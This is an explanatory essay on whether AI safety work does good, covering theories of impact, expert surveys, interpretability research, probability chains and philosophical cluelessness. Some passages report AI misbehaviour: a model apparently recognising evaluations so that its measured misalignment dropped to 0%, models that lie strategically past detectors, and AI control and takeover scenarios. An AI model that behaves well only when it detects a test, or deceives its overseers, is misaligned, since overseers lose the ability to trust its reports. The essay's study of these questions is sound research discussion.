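# Does AI safety work help? The case that its effects are unclear or harmful

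## What the critics claim and what would count as evidence

AI safety work is research, policy, advocacy and organisation-building that aims to reduce large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. These harms include AI-assisted terrorism, the loss of human control over AI systems and, in the worst case, human extinction. Critics include people who have done this work or worked at companies that build AI. Some think it achieves nothing, some think nobody can tell what it achieves, and some think it makes matters worse.

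AI safety has no agreed definition. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, which people in the field often treat as marginal. The dispute over whether safety work helps is mostly about work on catastrophic harm, where nobody can check results against a record of past harm.

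Some technical researchers try to change how AI systems behave, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Others work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Testers measure what a model can do, such as whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and sometimes pose as malicious users. Policy specialists draft laws and standards, advocates try to persuade the public and officials, and training programmes bring in new researchers. Much of the technical work now happens inside AI companies rather than universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. A frontier company, one that builds the most capable models, may therefore employ both the people who make a model more powerful and the people who try to make it safe.

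A theory of impact, often called a theory of change, is the chain of causes by which a piece of work is supposed to reduce harm. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, a guide for students, describes it as a step-by-step plan and recommends asking who would have to act differently for the work to matter. One example comes from "pragmatic interpretability", a research programme in the survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. Its theory is that researchers who apply interpretability to concrete problems can quickly build monitoring tools, which will help to detect such things as a model's hidden goals. For this to make anyone safer, the tools have to keep working as models become more capable, and a company has to use them before release and hold the model back if they find something. Rivals also have to refrain from releasing an equally dangerous model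 in the meantime.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn against demanding such a chain from every project. They argue that failures in complex systems have many interacting causes, and that a researcher who improves an organisation's safety culture or makes a safety feature cheaper may reduce risk without fixing any particular fault. If they are right, some useful work will never have a clear theory of impact, which will make it harder to distinguish from work that does nothing.

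### Four claims

Critics and defenders often run together four claims that need different evidence:

1. The work has no effect. Nobody uses the findings, or companies would have reached them just as soon without help.
2. The effect of the work is unknown. This is a claim about what people know, and it can be true whatever the work is really doing.
3. Some effects of the work are harmful. One well-documented case is enough to establish this.
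4. The total effect of the work is harmful or, in the usual phrase, the work is net negative. To establish this, someone has to weigh all the effects, good and bad.

Hardly anyone disputes that some effects of AI safety work are harmful. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) lists eight ways safety work might do damage, but still thinks it more likely than not that the work has done good overall. A list of possible harms is not enough to determine the overall effect.

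Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% (all figures here are invented). A research group publishes a method for finding hidden goals in models. Companies use it to catch some dangerous models, which lowers the chance by 0.5 percentage points. The method also makes models more dependable, so customers buy more of them and companies rush to build stronger ones, which raises the chance by 0.2 points. The chance is now 9.7%, so the method was good overall despite its harmful effect. If the rush had added 0.7 points instead, the same kinds of effects would have raised the chance to 10.2%.

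### Measuring an effect nobody can observe

The *counterfactual effect* of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a research group develops a method that a company's own engineers would have found a year later, the group can take credit only for the method arriving a year sooner. The same reasoning applies to harms, so a defender of safety work who says that industry would soon have invented a profitable technique anyway must accept that the technique's safety benefits might have come anyway too.

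*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A funder might give the method a 60% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2 points. The expected reduction is then 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.10 points, so the work looks worth funding despite a large chance that it does harm. If the bad case were a rise of 0.5 points instead, the result would be 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 points, a small expected harm, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

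*Sign uncertainty* means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad, and it comes in degrees. Schmied puts the chance that safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%" and adds that this estimate could easily shift. Schmied also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who thinks the odds of doing good approach "50+ε%", or slightly better than even, as one learns about more considerations. Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause to work in. The funder's sum shows how someone can hold both views, because near-even odds can come with a large expected benefit or harm, depending on how much is at stake on each side. Some philosophers think even a figure such as 60% assumes too much. They use the term *cluelessness* for having reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them against each other.

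A *backfire effect* is a route by which an action worsens what it was meant to improve, or harms others. Bad regulation might concentrate power or raise the risk of conflict between great powers. Activists can turn people against their own cause, and weak research can create a false sense of security. Even technical researchers who stay out of politics face this problem because, as Karnofsky points out, policy will depend partly on how tractable alignment research (the attempt to give AI systems the aims their makers intend) appears to be. Two of the entries on Schmied's list depend largely on moral questions, so two people could agree about every consequence of a project and still disagree about whether it is good or bad overall. One question is whether a takeover by humans using AI might be worse than a takeover by AI. The other is whether future AI systems might matter morally, in which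 case attempts to control them could wrong them.

A *capabilities externality* is an unintended contribution of safety work to more capable or more marketable AI. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of research on truthfulness, which can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate in general, and therefore more capable. They think extra capability has mixed effects on safety, since a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Showing that a capabilities externality is harmful therefore requires a further argument that faster progress is dangerous, which many people in the field believe.

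### The three strands of the critique, and the main reply

The critics' first claim is that AI safety researchers do not know what helps. Fortune (2026) reported one researcher's judgement that nobody has a reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If so, a funder choosing between two projects has little to rely on except the opinions of people who disagree with each other.

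The second criticism is that the causal chains are long and fragile. In the interpretability example, every link has to hold, and most depend on people the researchers do not control. A chain that breaks halfway can also do more harm than no chain at all. For example, a detector that works on today's models but fails without warning on stronger ones would reassure a company when it should be worried.

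The third claim is that safety work can speed up a race to build powerful AI, or make the race look responsible. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading frontier companies. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how people at Anthropic who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic motive for keeping it ahead, and can more easily justify compromises on safety. Four years earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika had rejected the argument that the team with the purest motives should race ahead. They doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that more resources for safety research might reduce the risk further.

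These arguments conflict more than critics tend to admit. The first two support the claim that the effect of safety work is unknown. The third supports the claim that some effects are harmful, and some critics think it also shows that the overall effect is harmful. But someone who believes that nobody can trace the consequences of safety work has little basis for claiming that they are bad on balance.

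Defenders of AI safety work mainly reply that other causes face comparable uncertainty. Health aid, farm animal welfare and climate policy also have side effects that nobody can fully trace, yet few people conclude that charities should give them up. This reply works only if the uncertainties are similar in size and kind. A sceptic could still answer that the other causes deserve more doubt than they get.

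The question has become pressing in late 2026 because AI models are far stronger than they were a year ago and the companies have even stronger ones they have not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. The sources said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, one of which an Anthropic mathematician had used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Safety staff disagree about whether to work at these companies. Carlsmith (2025) explained a decision to join Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, while Benton (2026) explained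 a decision to leave it for the independent evaluator METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, grants in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that there are real reasons to stay but thinks that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough.

### What each kind of evidence can show

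Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether AI safety work helps, because it would require two copies of the world, one with the work and one without. The work might have reduced the risk even if a catastrophe happened, and ten years without a catastrophe would not prove that it had succeeded. People have only partial evidence, of several kinds.

Expert testimony can show what well-placed people believe and how far they agree. When experienced researchers contradict each other about whether a project helps, some of them must be wrong, which is a reason for doubt. Testimony is weak evidence of the total effect, partly because the witnesses have something at stake. Bengio admits to years of motivated reasoning, in which he believed whatever let him continue work he enjoyed. Paid safety researchers and people who have just resigned in protest may be tempted to do the same.

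Philosophical argument can show what follows from ignorance, such as whether people who cannot foresee the distant effects of an action still have good reason to take it, but it cannot show how large those effects are. In a formal model, a theorist can specify what two competing developers want and know, then prove that under those assumptions a safer technology leads both to take more risk. The proof shows that the backfire effect is possible and under what conditions, but not whether real companies meet those conditions. Experiments with volunteers, who usually play for small sums of money, can test some of the assumptions about behaviour.

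Statistics on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can show whether safety scores rise only because models are becoming more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both safety and general capability, so that others can see whether a method made a model safer than it would have become anyway. No benchmark directly measures how much a better safety score lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

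Case histories can show that a mechanism has operated at least once, for example that a technique developed for safety later helped sell products. That is enough to support the claim that some effects are harmful. To estimate the total effect, a historian also has to estimate when somebody else would have found the technique and what they would have done with it.

How AI companies act is evidence of whether safety findings change their decisions. Delaying a profitable model after a bad test result is better evidence than publishing a promise to do so, although the company may have delayed because the product wasn't ready or because it feared bad publicity.

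Comparing AI safety with other causes can show whether the doubts about it are unusual. In global health, researchers can give a treatment to some villages at random and compare deaths there with deaths in the other villages, so they may know a programme's direct benefit even while they argue about its side effects. AI safety researchers have no comparable count of the catastrophes their work has prevented.

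## What researchers and funders say about which work helps

Many alignment researchers call their field *preparadigmatic*, meaning that it has no shared account of its problem, its methods or what counts as progress. The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on how sciences mature, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. For Kuhn, a paradigm is an approach that researchers adopt because it has solved some of the problems their field considers pressing. They can then stop arguing about foundations and work on puzzles whose solutions their colleagues will recognise. A field without a paradigm has rival schools, each with its own concepts and its own idea of a good result. Research on electricity was like this in the early eighteenth century, until Benjamin Franklin's theory explained enough of the experiments to win over most researchers.

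If AI safety is in the same state, funders cannot reliably direct money and talent to what works. Researchers with different views of the problem may disagree about whether the same paper is a breakthrough or a distraction, and a funder has no neutral way to decide between them. In physics, experiments usually settle such disputes because rival theories predict different results. Rival approaches to alignment may differ only in what they predict about systems far more capable than today's, and some researchers fear that the first real test will come too late to correct a failure.

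Some alignment researchers reply that Kuhn's scheme has weak support. They say it rests mainly on the case studies in his book, and they know of no study that defines "paradigm" precisely and tests the idea on recent science. Their doubt is reasonable, but the funding argument doesn't depend on Kuhn's scheme, only on the premise that researchers lack a common standard of progress.

Another reply is that AI safety research is more like the Apollo programme than like physics. AI safety researchers want to produce a powerful AI system that is good for humanity, and they disagree more about how to do it than about the goal. Apollo's engineers argued about whether to fly directly to the Moon's surface or send down a small lander from lunar orbit, but they knew what success would look like. However, they could test their rockets without a crew, and they already had a reliable theory of how objects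 move in space. Alignment researchers have no equally reliable theory of how an AI system's goals form.

Others accept Kuhn's account but reject the conclusion that researchers must first agree on a framework. In that account, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that all the schools care about. They therefore think researchers should find out which problems their rivals consider important and solve some of them. This advice is useful only if the rival schools agree on some important problems, which surveys can help to check.

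### How far the experts agree

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For importance, they rated whether solving an area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores.

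Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, while traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. All but one respondent rated at least one area highly on both questions. They agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms.

Few people rated each area. The top-ranked one, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, got a perfect importance score from three people, and the average area had about five raters. The importance question also covers only the case where the research succeeds and somebody uses the results. Respondents had no way to say that work in an area would increase the risk. Someone who thought so could only "strongly disagree" that it would reduce the risk, the same answer someone would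 give if they thought the work was useless. In a written comment, one respondent worried that advances in capabilities might offset the safety benefits of the top-ranked area.

Governments and companies have also taken part in setting priorities. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes research priorities that an eight-person committee drafted and then revised with comments from more than 100 participants at an April 2025 conference. The participants came from 11 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as researchers from leading Chinese universities. It divides technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The document is good evidence that people from competing companies and countries can agree on a list of topics, but it does not rank them, so participants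 could all endorse it while disagreeing about which topics matter. It also leaves out policy research and describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* covers a wider range of ideas, including some that few people work on. Its compilers started with more than 2,000 links, kept about 700 and sorted them into research agendas, spending about two hours on each entry. A companion page, *Orthodox Problems*, matches 24 agendas to the problem of specifying human values but only six to corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown. The difference could mean that corrigibility is neglected, or that researchers avoid it because they see no way to make progress. The review also contains mistakes that a funder might not spot. A commenter found that one entry listed three research outputs under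 titles that did not exist and cited a critique that does not seem to exist either.

People who lead organisations in the field have different priorities from the technical experts. The organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked attendees to choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance were among the most popular choices, while technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%. Some of the leaders who did not choose technical research may think it is useful but already has enough people and money.

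### Interpretability changes its theory of impact

Interpretability is a good test of whether researchers can learn that a popular line of work is not working. Mechanistic interpretability was one of the directions that most excited the 17 people interviewed for *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* (2024). Its most ambitious form aims to reverse-engineer a whole model, which might let researchers see whether the model was planning to deceive them.

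The ambitious version of interpretability already had critics. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a response to a long list of ways the research might help. By July 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had lowered his hopes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said interpretability gives a partial view of a model's thinking and that people would have to combine it with other techniques.

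In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, partly because progress had been disappointing. The team now starts with a goal that would help people prepare for very powerful AI. It then looks for a "proxy task", a problem in a current model that is similar enough to the real one to test whether a method works.

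The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains why. These tools break down a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can try to interpret. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a better score meant for safety. They learned more by testing the tools on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a detector built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided the tools did not justify so much of the field's effort.

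Nanda's team cites work at Anthropic as one example of good practice. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers at the company subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A company that trusted the first score would have thought its model safer than it was. The team notes that the pattern might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that this happened.

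The change of course is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim. Researchers found that a method did less than they had hoped and moved on to other work. But they tested the method on tasks with current models, and they still have to assume that success on those tasks will carry over to more dangerous models. Nanda's team warns that researchers can optimize too much for a proxy. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that openly write "I should lie now" and then miss a model that lies strategically.

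*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, defends the field's original goal of fully understanding how models work. Gao argues that if researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and that future AI will probably look very different from today's models. He also thinks the field has made more progress than pessimists say. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, components that each contain 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models specially trained to be easy to understand. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, and he accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

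Other critics doubt that the pragmatic approach is a stable compromise. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that researchers will end up valuing only the work that improves a metric, even if it teaches them nothing about how models think. They would also have to do the extra work of looking inside a model while competing with simpler methods that don't require it. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the work serves. Ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, but pragmatic interpretability may only make existing strategies somewhat more effective.

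These disputes are about what counts as progress, as one would expect if the field is preparadigmatic. In the comments on the Google DeepMind essay, the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah also disagreed about whether whole areas of safety work do any good. Ngo thinks interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent, are almost the only parts of the field that seem robustly good. He could not tell whether RLHF, evaluations (which the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked highly) and nearly all governance work are good, bad or neutral on average. Shah replied that any of this work could turn out to be net negative, as could a donation for malaria nets, but that the work as a whole substantially reduces expected risk.

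### The odds that one person's work helps

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky was optimistic about the available AI safety projects but doubtful about their total effect. He had joined Anthropic that year. He said that the field now offers plenty of well-defined projects and listed 39 he would like to see. They include training deceptive models to study deception, and building filters against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. He said much of the earlier work had been theorising or trying to persuade people that the risk was real.

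The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, then asked whether people doing such projects could be about 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky replied. He was talking about one person's effect on the long-run future, over billions of years. For narrower aims he thought 60 to 40 more reasonable, and he said that malaria nets would also be close to 50/50 if one counted their effects on all future generations. His two statements are compatible, because an engineer can measure whether a filter blocks jailbreaks without knowing whether it will leave the world better off in the end.

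Karnofsky also thought that doing much more of everything would probably have better odds than 51 to 49, because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, and that the outcomes are independent. With 101 projects, the chance that they do more good than harm overall is about 58%. With 10,001, it is about 98%. So someone can doubt almost every project and still be confident in the field.

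The calculation depends heavily on the projects being independent. If they all rely on a single assumption that has a 51% chance of being right, and all do harm if it is wrong, their total effect has only a 51% chance of being good, however many projects there are. A grantmaker at a fund that supports AI safety and other work on the long-term future discussed this problem with prospective donors around 2023. Projects to recruit new researchers, for instance, might look independent but all end up supplying staff to companies that build more powerful models. A single very bad grant might also outweigh all the good ones.

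The same grantmaker declined to assure donors that giving to the fund would do more good than harm. They doubted that anyone working on the long-term future could find projects with much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good. When assessing applications, the fund's staff considered the risk that a project would advance AI capabilities, but they weighed it against other considerations, and a donor who cared only about avoiding such harms might do better to give elsewhere. So at least some funders knowingly support work they think has a substantial chance of doing harm.

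Unlike Karnofsky's 51%, Schmied's figure of 60%, from *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, is about the whole field's record so far. Schmied offered it partly because he thought people in the field were too confident, which might lead them to act when they should hold back. Neither he nor Karnofsky derived his figure from data, so the difference between the two is weak evidence about how much good the work does.

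### Selection, self-interest and missing feedback

People who conclude that AI safety work is useless or harmful often leave the field or never join it, so surveys of the field tend to miss them. The choice of respondents can also affect the results, as the summit survey shows. One attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had circulated memos urging more attention to the danger of humans using AI to seize power. In the survey, 73% of respondents said this danger deserved more resources. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the survey was partly a response to existing disagreements. When another survey asked AI researchers in general what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

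Self-interest is hard to remove from this kind of evidence because the people who know most about a research area usually work in it. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and because the answers were anonymous, they could not check whether respondents favoured their own subjects. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, which gives him a financial reason to think well of the company and readers a reason to be cautious about his case for working there. His doubts about the odds of doing good are more credible, since they don't help the company recruit.

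Researchers may also agree because they talk to each other. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers were good at predicting which approaches their colleagues considered promising, but they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment.

Doctors and weather forecasters can improve their judgement by comparing what they expected with what happened. Funders of AI safety work get much less of this feedback, and some have not collected the feedback they could. The grantmaker who wrote to donors admitted that the fund had kept poor records of grants that did harm and could not list its ten worst, though it was working on the problem. Better records could show that a grant had wasted other researchers' time or helped a company build a stronger model. But the fund would still need to know what would have happened without the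 grant to learn whether it had made a catastrophe more likely.

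## Long causal chains and effects nobody can foresee

Funders get so little feedback that they have to judge most projects by predicting their effects. Two philosophical arguments suggest that they should have little confidence in these predictions. One is that safety work helps only if every event in a long series goes right. The other is that the work has so many further effects that nobody can say whether its overall effect is good, even if everything goes to plan.

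### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a research group wants to build a test for dangerous capabilities. For the test to prevent a disaster, six things have to happen:

1. The group builds the test.
2. The test detects the danger in a new model.
3. The company that made the model believes the result.
4. The company acts on it by fixing the model or holding it back.
5. Rivals do not simply fill the gap with an equally dangerous model.
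6. The harm does not happen anyway, for instance because someone steals the model.

If a project has six steps, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all six succeed is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Someone who is fairly confident about every step may therefore still have to expect the project to fail. The result also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. At 90% per step it is about 53%, and nobody can measure whether the chance that a company will believe a test, for example, is nearer 70% or 90%.

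The multiplication is sound but easy to misuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which makes about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of getting through the other two, compared with the 25% that Silver's method implied.

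Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way usually make three mistakes. The main one is to estimate the later stages without imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded. Once Trump had won the early contests, for example, he was a stronger candidate than forecasters had pictured in 2015. People also overlook other ways the outcome might come about, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so listing enough stages can make almost anything seem unlikely. If a sceptic split each step of the testing example in two and rated every half at 70%, the chance of success would fall from 12% to about 1%, although nothing about the project had changed.

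Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That is reasonable, because one bad election forecast is little evidence of how the method performs in general.

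In AI safety the steps are probably correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are favourable, with skilled testers and cautious companies, and each step has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise each step has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six succeed rises from 12% to about 37%. This example is extreme because a single hidden factor affects every step. The higher chance is also less reassuring than it seems, because the project succeeds less than 1% of the time in unfavourable conditions, so nearly all of its benefit comes where companies were already careful.

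People also adapt when a step fails. If a test misses a danger, researchers can build a better test. A second attempt with the same odds raises a step's chance of success from 70% to 91%, and second attempts at only the first two steps raise the whole chain's chance from 12% to 20%. Later steps allow fewer second attempts, because a company cannot take back a model once anyone can download it.

There may also be several routes to the same result. The test might lead a company to delay a model, a government to require safeguards, or a customer to refuse to buy. With three independent routes at about 12% each, the chance that at least one works is about 31%. If the routes share their last three steps, the chance falls to about 25%, because a failure at any of those steps blocks all three.

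All these calculations are about the size of the benefit, which a fragile chain can reduce but cannot turn into a harm. If success would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and failure would change nothing, a project with a 12% chance of success lowers the risk by 0.12 percentage points on average. The money might still do more good elsewhere.

To show that the work does no good on balance, a critic has to explain what happens when the chain breaks. In the original example there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the group builds a test that misses the danger, and the company might then release a model it would otherwise have held back. If this false reassurance raised the risk by about 0.56 points each time, it would cancel the expected benefit. So for the critic to be right, a failed test must do more than half as much damage as a successful one does good. That may be true,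 but it depends on how companies respond to tests, and the length of the chain is no evidence for it. Critics also often rely on chains of their own. For safety work to cause a disaster by speeding up AI, it might have to make a product more reliable, the product would have to earn more money as a result, the money would have to speed up research, and somebody would have to have been able toプevent the disaster in the time that was lost.

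### Simple and complex cluelessness

The chain argument is about the effects that researchers intend. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves asks what to do about unintended effects and distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about them.

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines helping an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys home, so they delay or hurry other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg and therefore which child is born. That child will spend a lifetime doing things that another child would not have done.

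These effects do not fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will on average be about 80 units above or below zero. Any benefit to the old lady is probably tiny by comparison.

Greaves thinks this *simple cluelessness* is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might failing to help her, and there is no reason to think one is more likely than the other. If the two possibilities are equally likely and equally bad, they cancel out, and helping her has the higher expected value because of the foreseeable benefit to her.

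This reasoning relies on a *principle of indifference*: one should consider possibilities equally likely if the evidence favours none of them. Many philosophers reject the principle because it can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could conclude that the chance of red is one half, by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or one tenth, by listing ten possible colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs restrictions but is clearly right in some cases, such as when one knows only that a coin will be tossed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

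In *complex cluelessness*, there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of an act will tend to be much better than those of the alternative, different reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The test for dangerous capabilities poses the same problem. It might make companies more careful, because they can no longer say that nobody has measured the danger. It might also make them less careful, because they can show a pass to regulators and customers. These arguments depend on different facts about different people, so nobody can assume that they balance.

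Greaves points out that ordinary decisions, such as which degree to take or whether to have children, often have this structure too. Most people make them without feeling paralysed. Greaves does not settle whether donors should worry less about cluelessness or whether something else about charitable giving explains their worry.

### A range of probabilities in place of one number

Suppose a safety project has a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe that could kill billions of people, and a 9% chance of causing an equally bad one. The project averts a net 0.01 catastrophes in expectation, which is an enormous benefit. If the chance of causing one is 11% instead, the project causes a net 0.01 catastrophes in expectation and is enormously harmful. Nobody can estimate to within two percentage points how likely a research project is to cause a catastrophe.

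A reasoner with precise credences still settles on one number. They fund the project at 9% and refuse at 11%. If they think both figures equally plausible, they can average them to 10%, which makes the project exactly as good as doing nothing. If they find 9% a little more plausible, say by 60 to 40, the average is 9.8% and they should fund it. They may admit that the figure is shaky and that an afternoon's research might change it, but until then they can use it to decide.

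Other people would say that the evidence doesn't support any single number. They have *imprecise credences*, meaning they represent their belief by a range of probabilities, here from 9% to 11%. The project is good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so they conclude that it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor exactly as good. Suppose the chance of averting a catastrophe rises to 10.5%. Someone who had thought the two options equal would now fund the project. For someone with imprecise credences, the balance runs from −0.5 to +1.5 percentage points, so the options remain incomparable until the chance of averting a catastrophe exceeds 11%.

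Philosophers disagree about what someone with such a range of probabilities may do, and Greaves compares three rules. Under the most liberal, an act is permissible unless an alternative is better for every probability in the range, so the funder may either fund the project or refuse. Under the strictest, an act is wrong if an alternative is better for even one probability in the range, which makes both choices wrong. Greaves prefers a rule under which it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible, because this best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. None of the three rules determines which choice the funder should make. Greaves also accepts that people who settle on a single probability may turn out to be right.

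The main objection to using ranges is that they make too many choices undecidable. If 99 estimates in a range favour a project and one does not, the project cannot be ranked against doing nothing. People usually have some idea which estimates are more plausible, and a funder who relies on the range alone ignores that information. The usual answer is that using it would require exact weights for the estimates, which would be as arbitrary as the single number the funder was trying to avoid.

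### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In these examples the reasoner can at least list what might happen. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody can do this for the largest questions. He is writing for people who want to do good impartially, giving weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. He uses *unawareness* to mean that some possible consequences have not occurred to anyone, and that people understand others too vaguely to say how good or bad they would be. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" could mean that an AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips or that it leaves 1% of it to humanity.

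DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, which tries to make AI systems safe to use even if they are working against their users. He considers four kinds of long-term future and asks how control research might change the probability of each. The table shows one of his comparisons, between two cases that differ only in the value of a future run by benevolent humans. The research has the same effect on the probabilities in both.

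| Who or what shapes the long-term future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have disempowered humans | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In case 1 the loss from fewer AI-run futures (−0.014) is smaller than the gain from more futures run by benevolent humans (+0.020). In case 2 that gain shrinks to 0.002, and the research does harm overall. In both cases the research achieves its immediate aim of making an AI takeover less likely. In another of DiGiovanni's comparisons it fails to do this, as might happen if companies became complacent, and the sign of the overall effect flips again. He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" and that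 nobody has grounds for much narrower ranges.

The table shows that the sign can change, but not that the two cases are equally plausible. In case 2, a future run by benevolent humans is worth less than a third as much as one run by AI systems that took power from them. Many people would give this case very little weight. DiGiovanni would reply that they cannot justify any particular weight. He quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who disagree with him and think no reasonable range of probabilities includes one at which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. So Greaves, who described complex cluelessness, does not think it defeats the case for reducing AI risk.

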